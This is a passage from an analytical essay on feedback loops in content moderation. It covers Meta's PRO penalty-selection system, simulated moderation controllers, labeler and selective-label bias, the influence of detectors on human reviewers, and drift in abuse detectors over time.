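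PRO has a separate prediction model for every combination of response and metric. Each model is trained only on accounts that received that response. To estimate what an account would have done after a different response, PRO relies on similar accounts that received that other response. This works only if the recorded features capture the important differences between accounts. The first training data come from the old hand-written rules, which disable the accounts that look worst. Until PRO has tried other responses on such accounts, it can't easily distinguish the effect of disabling an account from the effect of the traits that led to its being disabled.

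For an account that may be scraping (using software to copy other users' data), a system might, for example, count one lost day of activity as much as 1,000 scraping requests.

| Response | Requests prevented | Active days lost | Expected reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning | 3,000 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 300 |
| Temporary ban | 6,000 | 4 | 2,000 | 400 |

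The ban prevents twice as many requests, but the warning has the higher expected reward. PRO doesn't always choose the warning, because it explores by Thompson sampling, the randomized method that Meta rejected for its review queue. With these numbers, PRO chooses the ban about 16% of the time, when the ban has the highest randomly drawn reward. The ban's outcome then improves the estimate for similar accounts.

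Exploration in the review queue sends a post to a moderator, while exploration in PRO can penalize a user or let abuse continue. If the account in the example belongs to an innocent person, she may lose access for four days partly because Meta's models were uncertain about bans.

### Waiting for the outcome

PRO measures every outcome over a fixed period after the response. If that period were seven days, the newest complete training example each morning would be a week old. Meta retrains the models daily and uses more new examples than old ones, but this doesn't remove the delay. A shorter period lets PRO react faster, but it could miss a scraper who returns after ten days or a user who gradually stops using the platform.

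Other responses may also fall within the period. Suppose PRO warns an account on Monday and disables it on Wednesday. A seven-day count starting on Monday would credit the warning with the inactivity that followed disabling the account. PRO's features include earlier penalties but can't include later ones.

The same overlap can help a response whose value depends on what happens next. Wilson and colleagues mention collecting more evidence as a possible response. This prevents no abuse by itself, so it can earn a reward only if the evidence leads to a better response before the period ends. As a future improvement, they suggest Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that trains on sequences of actions and estimates their long-term value.

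PRO also ignores the effect of a response on other accounts. If a scraper loses one account and moves to another, PRO records a success for the first account and a new problem for the second.

### The tests on Instagram and Facebook

Meta tested PRO against scraping in 2023. It selected accounts flagged by at least one automation classifier, with each classifier's threshold set for 90% precision. It then randomly assigned the accounts to PRO or to the existing rules. Each group had about 546,000 accounts on Instagram and 495,000 on Facebook. The table gives results for 14 days, with scraping requests weighted by how much personal information they returned.

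| Outcome | Instagram, rules | Instagram, PRO | Facebook, rules | Facebook, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping requests per account | 16,700 | 6,830 | 3,540 | 3,380 |
| Active days per account | 2.94 | 2.98 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Days with a bug report, per 1,000 accounts | 2.50 | 2.80 | 1.20 | 0.96 |

Scraping fell by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook. Wilson and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, Instagram's rules were crude, and a typical one disabled any account with a high enough automation score. Facebook's rules also considered the account's age, its general abuse score and any recent recovery from a hack, and they could send the owner through account recovery instead of disabling the account. Second, Meta's engineers had spent much less effort tuning PRO for Facebook.

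The number of available responses may be another reason. On Instagram, PRO could choose from nine, including warnings, CAPTCHAs and codes sent by text message, while the typical rule used two. Some of the 59% may therefore come from having better responses available rather than from learning when to use them. A third group with hand-written rules for all nine responses would have separated the two effects.

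Because Meta assigned accounts to groups individually, a scraper with many accounts would have had some in each group. If PRO stopped some of them and the scraper shifted the work to the others, the difference between the groups would be larger than the actual reduction in scraping.

Meta found no statistically significant harm to users, but its measures were poor at detecting harm. It used bug reports as a sign of mistaken penalties, since users who are wrongly locked out may think the site is broken. Fewer than three accounts in 1,000 filed one, so PRO had little to learn from. Its prediction error for bug reports was 1.13 on Instagram and 0.99 on Facebook, on a scale where predicting zero for everyone would give 1. Bug reports rose 12% on Instagram, which could be due to chance (p = 0.089) or could be a real increase.

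Active days are easier to predict but ambiguous in this population, because roughly nine in ten of the accounts were probably automated. Meta measured an average rise of 0.04 active days. The same average would result if the innocent tenth each lost half a day under PRO and the others each gained a tenth of a day. The gain for the others is plausible, since PRO can give a warning where the old rules would have disabled the account. The result is therefore compatible with either no harm or considerable harm to innocent users.

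### When conditions changed

In two of five case studies on how PRO responded to changes, it performed badly until engineers added something to the reward. It had been sending verification codes by text message as if they were free. After engineers added the cost of messages, spending on them fell by 80% in a controlled test, with no significant change in scraping. PRO had also been too harsh on people who used Instagram's mobile website. When engineers added active days on that site as a separate metric, activity there rose by 68% and scraping fell by 12%. Meta considered this problem too urgent for a controlled test, so these two figures compare one week with another and could reflect the effects of other changes.

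In both cases, people noticed the problem before PRO could learn to avoid it. The overall number of active days had always included the mobile website's users, but their losses were too small to change the total much. Wilson and colleagues recognize the same problem with "power users", honest people whose heavy use looks automated. They are so few that mistakes about them barely affect the overall metrics.

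PRO adapted when a response stopped working. A bug left some Instagram users stuck in an identity check that asked for photographs of their faces. Once new data reflected the problem, PRO stopped selecting the check, two days after the bug was observed and without an engineer having to remove it from the available responses.

In a two-week test, a warning that users had to acknowledge before continuing reduced scraping by 15%, and PRO chose it 13% of the time. A month later, some scrapers had learned to get past the warning, and PRO was choosing it only 4% of the time. In the example above, if the warning prevented 1,000 requests instead of 3,000, its expected reward would fall to 500, and PRO would usually choose the ban instead.

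Adding a response can also worsen results at first. When Meta introduced one on Facebook that limited an account to a single login session, PRO's choices fluctuated for about a month, with more automated requests and less user activity during that time. By the last five days of the test, the new response had reduced automated requests by 3%.

### From scraping to speech

The basic method also applies to speech, since a platform can warn an author, demote a post or suspend an account and then measure what follows. Wilson and colleagues leave open how well PRO would work on other kinds of abuse. The main obstacle is counting the abuse, because deciding whether a later post is hateful is itself a moderation decision. Scraping is easier to count because Meta's analysts can write rules that identify it in the request logs, for example by the name of the software that sent the request.

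If the platform uses a detector to count later violations, the reward doesn't reflect the violations the detector misses. Imagine a user who writes ten hateful posts a week, six of which the detector catches. After a warning, she writes ten more in coded language, and it catches two. PRO would record a reduction of two-thirds and warn more users like her, although she only learned to avoid detection. Moderators could check a random sample of later posts from users who received each response, but they would need to read many posts to compare several responses.

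The harms are also harder to count. A wrongful suspension shows up in the data as fewer active days, but a user who stops discussing her religion after a mistaken removal may log in just as often, so her loss never appears. The responses also differ in what they can achieve. A CAPTCHA, for example, won't stop a person from posting racist abuse, because a person can solve it.

Meta's tests also left out doubtful cases, because they used only accounts that its classifiers had flagged with high confidence. The results are probably a useful guide for spam from automated accounts, which is similar enough to scraping. For satire, reclaimed slurs or disputed political claims, the results are mainly evidence that a system can choose between penalties once somebody has reliably counted the violations.

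### Steering a simulated platform

PRO predicts outcomes for separate accounts. In September 2026, Tessa and colleagues instead treated the whole platform as one system to steer. Their simulated moderator observes three totals at every step: the harmfulness of posts, the number of posts, and the engagement they receive. Its objective is to reduce average harmfulness to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 while keeping posting and engagement at their unmoderated levels.

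For each total, the loss is the square of the relative gap from the target. Posting 20% below its target adds 0.04 to the loss, and posting 60% below adds 0.36. The moderator is also penalized for responses that are too harsh or too mild for the post. It can do nothing, warn, demote, remove or ban. In the simulation, a warning lowers the user's future harmfulness by 10% on average. A removal lowers both future harmfulness and future activity by 20%, and a ban ends all activity.

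Tessa and colleagues simulated 10,000 users over 100 steps in two scenarios. In the stationary scenario, only moderation changes users' underlying behavior. In the surge scenario, an outside event, such as a contentious election, temporarily makes users more harmful. The table gives the average total loss over ten runs, so lower is better.

| Moderator | Stationary | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0.621 | 1.565 |
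| Removes posts above a fixed threshold | 0.677 | 1.298 |
| Adjusts the removal threshold to platform harmfulness | 0.625 | 1.310 |
| Matches the response to the post's severity | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Predictive controller | 0.080 | 0.912 |
| Error-correcting controller | 0.065 | 0.661 |

The predictive controller estimates the present and future effects of each response and picks the one with the lowest expected loss. The error-correcting controller uses the current gap, the accumulated past gaps and the latest change to set the strength of the intervention, then uses similar predictions to choose responses.

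In the stationary scenario, removing posts above a fixed threshold did worse than doing nothing because it reduced posting and engagement so much. That ranking depends on the loss weighting its components equally. If harmfulness counted double, the loss would rise to about 1.08 for doing nothing and stay at 0.68 for the fixed threshold.

How far ahead the moderator looks also affects how harshly it acts. When the predictive controller looked at most one step ahead, it relied heavily on bans early in the simulation. When it looked 50 steps ahead, it used almost none, because it accounted for the posts that banned users would never write. PRO's fixed measurement period could create the same bias toward harsh responses if it ended before most of the harm to users appeared. The error-correcting controller did about as well without looking ahead, apparently because repeated feedback let it adjust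 its actions.

A controller like this can work without identifying the cause of every change. It intervenes more when harmfulness rises, whether because of an election or because it intervened too little earlier. But it can also react too strongly to a problem that would have passed on its own. Most of the simulated moderators suppressed the surge but also sharply reduced posting and engagement, which mostly did not recover afterward. The error-correcting controller restored much more of both.

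The simulation leaves out the hardest parts of learning from outcomes. It gives the moderator the exact harmfulness of each post, so violations can't go unnoticed for lack of feedback. It also gives the moderator the average effect of each response in advance. Those effects are permanent, banned users never return under another name, and users don't influence one another. Tessa and colleagues show how to add delays, limited budgets and unknown effects to the equations, but they haven't simulated them. Their results therefore support coordinating responses across a platform when the effect of each response is known in advance. PRO had to learn those effects from data. Each of its training sets contained 8 million accounts, and the abuse it addressed was of a kind that software could count.

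## How does biased feedback enter the loop and persist?

Every feedback loop described so far depends on people judging posts correctly. Bias can come from those people, from the choice of posts they see, and from the detector's influence on their verdicts. It persists because each round's verdicts train the next detector, and because moderators may never see the posts that would expose a mistake.

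### Dialect and offensiveness

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether labelers mistake a dialect for abuse. They used two collections of tweets labeled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. A model based on vocabulary estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. That probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

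Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection labeled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. These error rates are measured against the crowdworkers' labels, so they exclude harmless tweets that both a crowdworker and the classifier marked as offensive. The real rate for African American English could therefore be higher.

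The smaller collection is also unusual, because its creators searched for terms from a hate-speech database and crowdworkers labeled 77% of the tweets offensive. The gap was smaller on ordinary tweets from people who had reported their race. On average, the same classifier gave tweets by Black users a 20% probability of being offensive and tweets by White users a 13.5% probability. This comparison shows bias only if neither group's tweets are more offensive on average, as Sap and colleagues assume.

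Their experiment with labelers doesn't depend on this assumption. They gathered five new ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. Without added context, workers rated tweets in African American English as potentially offensive to somebody 42.5% of the time. The figure was 33.1% when workers saw which dialect the tweet was probably in, and 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the added context changed the ratings. The changed ratings may not all have been more accurate, since some workers may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced.

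The classifiers are now old, but the bias appeared with more than one set of labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes another 2019 study that found the same bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

Hiring labelers from the affected group may not remove the bias. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), labelers' race made no difference to how they rated posts in African American English, but labelers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as more racist. Members of a group can also disagree about its language. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues for looking beyond a simple division between insiders and outsiders.

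### Whose standards the labels reflect

Labelers can also be too lenient about abuse that mainly troubles other people. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used removal judgments from 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Comparing judgments of the same comments, they estimate that women would remove 33% of comments and men 30%. They estimate that Asian respondents would remove 39% and Black respondents 35%, both more than White respondents.

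Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators. For each comment, one team member's recorded judgment decided whether it stayed up. They measured the percentage by which removing comments reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group even when the team matched the American population.

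These findings are compatible with those of Sap and colleagues. A detector trained on such labels could remove a Black user's harmless posts and leave up comments she would want removed. Making it stricter or more lenient would worsen one problem or the other.

Using several labelers per post reduces random mistakes but, as with Bilibili's juries, can't correct a mistake that most of them share. It can even make a minority's view count for less. If 30% of labelers understand a phrase correctly, one chosen at random gets the post right 30% of the time, but a majority vote of five gets it right only 16% of the time and requires five times as many labels. In Chen and Lee's simulation, lesbian, gay and bisexual users had less protection than others until they made up about 40% of the team, or about 70% under a majority vote of five. The 70% figure is less certain because Chen and Lee had to estimate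 many of the votes for comments that respondents hadn't rated.

Platforms can instead keep the disagreement in the data. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) trains a detector to predict how different groups of labelers would judge a comment about different groups of people. This preserves views that a majority vote would erase, but the platform must collect personal information about its labelers. When the predictions conflict, the platform still has to decide whose view determines whether the comment stays up.

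### Language models as labelers

Language models can label far more posts than people can, but they apply different standards. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used Anthropic's Haiku to label 1.25 million comments posted under news articles. Haiku flagged 22.3% of them, including 65% of the comments that people had labeled toxic and 19% of the rest. Those rates imply that people labeled about 76 of every 1,000 comments toxic. Haiku would flag 49 of these 76, along with 174 that people had not labeled toxic. The human labels may be wrong about some of the 174, but a detector trained on Haiku's labels would learn a much stricter standard.

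Language models also tend to agree with one another. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of social media posts about American elections, they agreed more than human labelers did. The study treats this as a sign of stable labeling, and a majority vote among the models improved their performance. But models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake about the same dialect. When people disagree, engineers can at least see that a label is doubtful, and they would lose that signal if they replaced those people with models that share a bias.

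### Posts that nobody reviews

Because of selective labels, even perfect labelers can produce biased data. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where if the judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have failed to return.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes this as

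Y = Z × Y*,

where Y* is the true label, Z is 1 if somebody observed it and 0 if not, and Y is what the data contain. In moderation, Y* would be 1 for a violation. A violation that no moderator reviewed then has Y = 0, the same as an innocent post.

Suppose two equally large communities, A and B, each break the rules in 5% of their posts. A platform can review 100 posts a day and happens to assign 60 reviews to A and 40 to B. Moderators can expect to find three violations in A and two in B. If engineers assume these counts show where violations occur and divide the next 100 reviews in proportion, they will split them 60 to 40 again. If the platform had started with an 80 to 20 split, the expected counts would have been four and one, and that split would have seemed just as justified.

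A rule that sends every review to the community with the larger total is worse. If reviewers find three violations in A and two in B on the first day, A gets all 100 reviews on the second. The expected totals are then eight and two, and a day later 13 and two. B's total can't rise because nobody reviews its posts. Which community is excluded depends partly on luck. About one time in four, reviewers find more violations in the first 40 reviews of B than in the 60 of A, and A gets no further reviews.

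### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) analyzes a less extreme rule. The paper studies software that sends police patrols to areas with many recorded crimes, but its model is easy to restate for moderation. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded violation in community A and a black ball for each one in community B. The system draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends a moderator to review a post in the corresponding community. If the moderator finds a violation, the system adds another ball of the same color.

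When both communities break the rules equally often, the system never learns that they do. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck. With three red balls and two black ones at the start, the final share of red averages 60%, but it ends up below half nearly one time in three.

If the violation rates differ even slightly, one color eventually makes up nearly all the balls in the urn. With rates of 10% and 11%, the system eventually sends all its reviews to the 11% community, although a split of 48 to 52 would match the rates. This can take a very long time. Starting from 1,000 balls of each color, the urn would typically have to grow to more than ten billion times its original size before the 11% community got nine reviews in ten.

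The takeover can be much faster when the areas' incident rates differ more and the system forgets old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and modeled forgetting by removing each ball with a probability of 1% per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the busier area, which should have received 57% of them based on its share of incidents.

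Reports from residents reduce the distortion because they add crimes to the record without a patrol. The area with the 11% rate should get 52.4% of patrols. By the paper's formula, it ends up with 53.6% if reports and crimes found by patrols have equal weight, and 62.4% if reports have only a tenth of the weight.

### Correcting for who was reviewed

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn model by discarding some of the violations it finds. If A gets 60% of the reviews, the system discards 60% of the violations found there and 40% of those found in B. Of the three violations expected in A and the two expected in B, it keeps an average of 1.2 from each community. Reweighting is less wasteful because it keeps every violation and divides each community's count by that community's share of reviews. Three divided by 0.6 and two divided by 0.4 both give five, so the next 100 reviews should be split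 evenly.

Reweighting becomes unreliable when a community gets few reviews. If B gets one review in 100, each violation found there counts as 100. The estimate for B is then zero on 19 days out of 20 and 100 on the other day. The average is still the correct five, but a system that reacted to each day's estimate would swing wildly. If B gets no reviews, reweighting can't work because it has no data to use.

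Reweighting also assumes that reviewed posts represent the unreviewed ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* states two conditions for its estimates. Among cases with the same recorded features, the chance of being labeled must not depend on the true label, and every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled. A moderation queue can easily violate both, because moderators may pick posts for reasons the data don't record, and a detector may never send them certain kinds of post.

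De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for selective labels often fail even when the data record everything relevant. They propose using cases where experts decide consistently. This could fill in some missing labels with little effort, but if moderators consistently misjudge a dialect, it would extend their mistake to posts they never reviewed.

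Reweighting also cannot correct the verdicts themselves. If 5% of posts in both A and B break the rules, but moderators wrongly judge 2% of the compliant posts in A to be violations and none in B, A appears to have a violation rate of 6.9%. With reweighting, the system would settle on giving A 58% of the reviews, which is far better than 100% but still reflects the moderators' bias.

### From patrols to posts

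In both policing and moderation, people can discover and record violations only where they look. But platforms have two advantages over police. They store the posts from a neglected community, so they can review a random sample later, while police can't go back and observe a street they didn't patrol. A detector also uses the content of posts, so violations found in one community can help it recognize similar ones in another. This helps less if the second community uses a different language or has its own forms of abuse.

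Meta's review queue has another safeguard, a bonus for uncertainty, but it calculates the bonus per risk model rather than per community. If a large community supplies many verdicts on a model, the bonus stays small even if moderators never see that model's scores for a small community.

Other assumptions in the urn model are too optimistic for moderation. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols and residents both record crime at its true rate, and acknowledge that their corrections might fail if this is false. User reports partly reflect who is unpopular, even when nobody coordinates them, so giving reports more weight could replace one bias with another. The policing results also come from equations and simulations, which show how a runaway loop can arise but not how often this happens on real platforms.

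### When moderators see the detector's answer

A detector that chooses posts for review can also influence the moderator's verdict, for example by showing her its score. If she follows the score, her verdict goes back to the detector as a label that seems to confirm it was right.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 30% of innocent posts in some dialect, while moderators working alone would wrongly flag 10%. If moderators follow the detector half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, their error rate is 20%. A detector retrained to reproduce their decisions would have the same error rate, and the next one 15%. If moderators follow the detector 90% of the time, the error rate falls only to 28% after one round and is still almost 20% after seven. If they always follow it, the rate stays at 30%. In this simple case, the detector's influence on moderators delays the correction and stops it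 only when they no longer judge for themselves.

Google tested this kind of assistance on its video reviewers, as Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*. The first version graphed the detector's scores over the length of the video. The second marked suspicious segments, which reviewers could accept or reject. Two ordinary reviewers and one expert judged each video, and the expert's verdict counted as correct.

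On videos sampled from live traffic, the graph raised precision by 10% and recall by 1% compared with unassisted review. Adding suggested segments raised precision by another 10% and recall by another 6%. Reviewers accepted 35% of the suggested segments, and 56% of the violations they marked did not overlap with any suggestion. Deodhar and colleagues conclude that there was little sign of reviewers blindly trusting the suggestions.

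The acceptance rate is weak evidence for that conclusion. Google had set the detector so that at least 40% of its suggestions should be right. If 40 of 100 suggestions are right and reviewers accept 35, all 35 could be correct, but 35 accepted at random would include only about 14 correct ones. The gain in precision is better evidence, since random acceptance would hardly have improved it. Deodhar and colleagues describe the experts as looking beyond the hints, which suggests the experts could see them too. If so, experts and ordinary reviewers may have shared some errors.

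Google retrained the detector on the additional labels, and its performance score rose by 5% to 9% in three policy areas. Reviewers had produced the test labels without seeing suggested segments, so the improvement can't simply come from testing the detector on labels that its own suggestions had influenced.

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) review studies from other fields and find that people with AI advice do not consistently do better than either people or AI alone. They cite an experiment in which people relied more on a model for cases that differed from its training data, even though it was less accurate on them. In moderation, this habit would be dangerous when posts use a dialect unlike those in the detector's training data.

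Lai and colleagues tested an alternative in which people decide in advance where to trust the model. In their experiment, 240 crowdworkers chose keywords, and the system acted only on comments that contained a keyword and that the model judged toxic. This was more precise than using the model alone, and it removes the model's influence on individual verdicts. However, nobody checks comments without a keyword, which brings back the problem of selective labels.

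### Flags on Wikipedia

A detector's influence can also make treatment more equal. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) studied a tool on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. The tool puts colored flags on edits that a model scores as likely to be damaging. Volunteers who check edits can also see whether the editor has an account and a user page. They tend to be suspicious of people without an account, so they may overlook bad edits by people who have one.

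The tool flags an edit when its score passes a threshold. Edits just above and just below that threshold should be almost equally good, so the flag probably causes any sudden jump in the share that volunteers undo. Volunteers undid about 25% of edits just below the "likely damaging" threshold and about 47% of those just above it.

The effect differed between groups of editors.

| Flag | Editors | Undone without flag | Undone with flag |
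|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | No account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | No account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Account, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

At the "likely damaging" threshold, the gap in how often volunteers undid edits by people with and without accounts fell from 18 percentage points to about 6. It narrowed because volunteers undid many more edits by account holders, not because they became more lenient toward people without accounts. Among account holders, the "maybe damaging" flag widened the gap between those with and without user pages from under 2 points to almost 11.

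TeBlunthuis and colleagues judged whether the extra reversals were fair by counting how often a third editor restored an edit that a volunteer had undone. For people without accounts, the "likely damaging" flag lowered this rate from 3.08% to 2.81% of undone edits, a small improvement. The study found no clear change for editors without user pages. Third editors may also have seen the flag and trusted it, in which case fewer restorations would not mean fewer mistakes.

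A flag may draw a volunteer's attention to an edit and may also persuade her that it is bad, but the study can't separate these effects. Flags help with selective labels if they mainly get more account holders' edits checked, but they spread the model's errors if they mainly persuade volunteers. The model was biased against people without accounts, even though the volunteers who labeled its training data could not see who had made each edit. One possible reason is that the training data also included edits by established editors, which the model's developers assumed were harmless.

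### What to hide from moderators

Blind review prevents a moderator from copying the detector, but it also takes away the detector's help. Without that help, Google's reviewers would lose most of the gains in precision and recall. As a compromise, a platform can hide the detector's output in a small share of reviews and use only those verdicts to test the next version. The platform then keeps most of the benefit of assistance, though labels from assisted reviews can still carry the detector's bias into training.

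Hiding everything else about a post would be a mistake. Wikipedia's labelers did not see who the editor was, which prevents prejudice against newcomers. But the crowdworkers in Sap and colleagues' experiment were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its dialect. A moderator may need to know how a community uses a phrase, but this can also reveal the author's race or religion to a prejudiced moderator. For posts where dialect matters, I would hide the score and show the context, but neither study tested that combination.

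### Who appeals

Appeals can correct a moderator or a detector, but only for people who use them. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts from each of two groups. Twenty authors appeal in the first group and five in the second, and every appeal succeeds. The platform records 20 mistakes against the first group and five against the second, so it appears to treat the second group better. If it retrains the detector on the restored posts, it also gets four times as many corrections from the first group.

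It is unclear how large such differences are on real platforms. They could arise if an appeal form is available only in some languages, or if people who expect unfair treatment don't complain. Newcomers may leave instead of complaining. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite research showing that new contributors are less likely to continue after a sanction, especially without a clear explanation. Wikipedia's third editors avoid part of this problem because they can restore an edit without a complaint from its author, though somebody still has to notice that it was removed.

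To reweight appeals, a platform would need to know how often wrongly punished people in each group appeal. It can't learn this from appeals alone, but it can estimate the rate by having moderators check a random sample of removals, including uncontested ones.

### Reviewing posts at random

Random review also helps with posts that a detector leaves up. It keeps a community from disappearing from the data and prevents the extreme weights that make reweighting unreliable.

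The main drawback of reviewing random posts is that moderators find fewer violations. Suppose 40% of posts in the ordinary queue break the rules, compared with 5% of random posts. If moderators moved 10 of their 100 daily reviews to random posts, split evenly between communities A and B, they would find 3.5 fewer violations a day. After 30 days, they would have reviewed 150 random posts from each community, and the margin of error on a 5% violation rate would be about 3.5 percentage points. That is enough to show that a neglected community has some violations, but not to tell a rate of 5% from one of 8%.

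Random selection doesn't correct the moderator's bias. If she mistakes a dialect for abuse, the community's violation rate estimated from a random sample will include her mistakes. People who know the dialect therefore need to judge some of the sample again, without seeing the first verdict or the detector's score. This makes each review more expensive, so the platform can afford fewer of them and has to accept a wider margin of error.

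## Why can a detector drift even while it keeps learning?

Even a fair and carefully checked verdict goes out of date. Retraining on newer verdicts helps but doesn't reliably keep a detector accurate, because the posts, the rules, the moderators and the detector itself all change.

### Four kinds of drift

Drift is a change in p(X, y), the joint distribution of posts X and their correct labels y. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022), a study of comments on a German newspaper's website, distinguishes two forms. In virtual drift, people write different things, so p(X) changes, but any given comment keeps the same correct label. In real drift, the correct label for the same comment changes, so p(y|X) changes.

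New content mostly causes virtual drift. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in the newspaper's comments in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in the next two months. Slang blurs the distinction between virtual and real drift, because a word can become an insult while the rules stay the same. "Gammon" meant ham before it became a political insult.

Rule changes cause real drift. If a platform bans a slur that it used to allow in jokes, its stored "harmless" labels for those jokes immediately become wrong.

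Moderators' standards can shift without announcement. A moderator who has read threats all morning might start to let milder insults pass. The best evidence comes from outside moderation. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) reports on nine people in an image-labeling project who passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by over 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. They stand out because of this drop, so they don't show what is typical. In moderation, a similar decline would be harder to notice because borderline posts have no agreed right answer.

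Finally, an update can change how the detector treats posts that haven't changed. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored a published set of texts with a later version of Perspective, a free tool that scores comments for toxicity. About 10,000 texts moved from toxic to non-toxic and about 200 moved the other way. Many of the largest drops in score were for texts with non-American names or technical jargon, so the update may well have removed false alarms. But a website that kept its old removal threshold would have unintentionally started enforcing a different standard.

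### How much accuracy detectors lose

Justen and colleagues studied 256,173 comments from November 2018 to June 2020, each labeled with the decision a moderator made before publication. They trained one classifier on the first year and another on an equally large sample from the whole period. On comments from the last eight months, the first classifier had an F1 of 0.590 and the second had 0.632.

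In the monthly results, the first classifier's score fell from 0.655 in November 2019 to 0.473 in June 2020. The second classifier, which had seen comments from the pandemic, fell about two-thirds as much, from 0.693 to 0.572. This may be partly because only a third of its training data came from the test period, but the later comments may also have been harder to judge. The gap between the two classifiers, which grew from 0.04 to 0.10, is a better measure of the damage done by old training data than the first classifier's decline alone.

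These classifiers relied on the 3,000 most frequent words and two-word phrases, so a word missing from that list couldn't affect the result. Language models process words in context, but they can lose accuracy too. Justen and colleagues cite an Italian study in which BERT, an early language model, lost 0.227 F1 over six months of hate-speech tests, while an older kind of classifier lost 0.284. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024), hate speech detection lost more performance on later data than any other social media task tested, partly because the share of hateful posts had changed.

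That share also makes a more recent test harder to interpret. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022, even though its training data ran to October 2023.

Most of this drop seems to come from a change in the mix of posts. Another model, FLAN-T5-small, apparently labeled every post harmless. If so, its scores imply that about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, compared with about 30% of the 2022 posts. Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught roughly 80% of hateful posts in both years but wrongly flagged about 30% of harmless posts in 2017 and about 36% in 2022. As with KuaiMod's benchmark, precision falls when violations are rarer, which lowers F1.

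A second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues avoids this problem. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a new word of the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict in more than 10% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Since the meaning stayed the same, unfamiliar vocabulary alone can change a verdict.

The newest test looks at how a model trained on recent data does on older posts. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) labeled 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022. A version of Meta's LLaMA-3 trained on data from 2020 to early 2023 had an F1 of 88.4 out of 100 on tweets from 2022 but 57.9 on tweets from 2013. A version trained on tweets from all ten years still reached only 64.0 on 2013, so most of the gap can't be due to the training period. GPT-5, which wasn't trained on the dataset, also did much worse on 2013 than on 2022. The older tweets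 seem to have been harder for every model.

The largest published drops in performance exaggerate how fast a detector decays, but some decay is real, and retraining can reverse it. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the performance of a classifier that predicted engagement with Stack Exchange questions declined over 52 weeks, and retraining every 13 weeks largely restored it. Those questions were already online, so the classifier's predictions couldn't affect them, whereas a moderation detector affects the content it later has to classify.

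### When the detector changes what people post

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions change the outcomes they are meant to predict. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest error on a fixed set of data. Here, each model θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ), so the error that matters is

performative risk = the average loss of θ on data from D(θ).

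A platform can't observe D(θ) before it deploys θ, so it usually trains on the data that the previous detector produced, deploys the result, and repeats.

A detector can keep retraining forever without becoming accurate, because users respond to its predictions. Suppose a platform hides posts with a certain phrase whenever its detector puts their chance of being abusive at 50% or more. While the platform hides them, abusive users drop the phrase and every remaining use is harmless. When the platform stops, abusive users return to the phrase and every use is abusive. If the detector predicts 100%, only harmless uses remain, so retraining changes the prediction to 0%. The abuse then returns, and the next retraining changes the prediction back to 100%. Every prediction is wrong by the time it takes effect. This can happen even if users aren't trying to fool the detector, since people also give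 up a phrase when it no longer gets a reaction.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining a stable model returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β.

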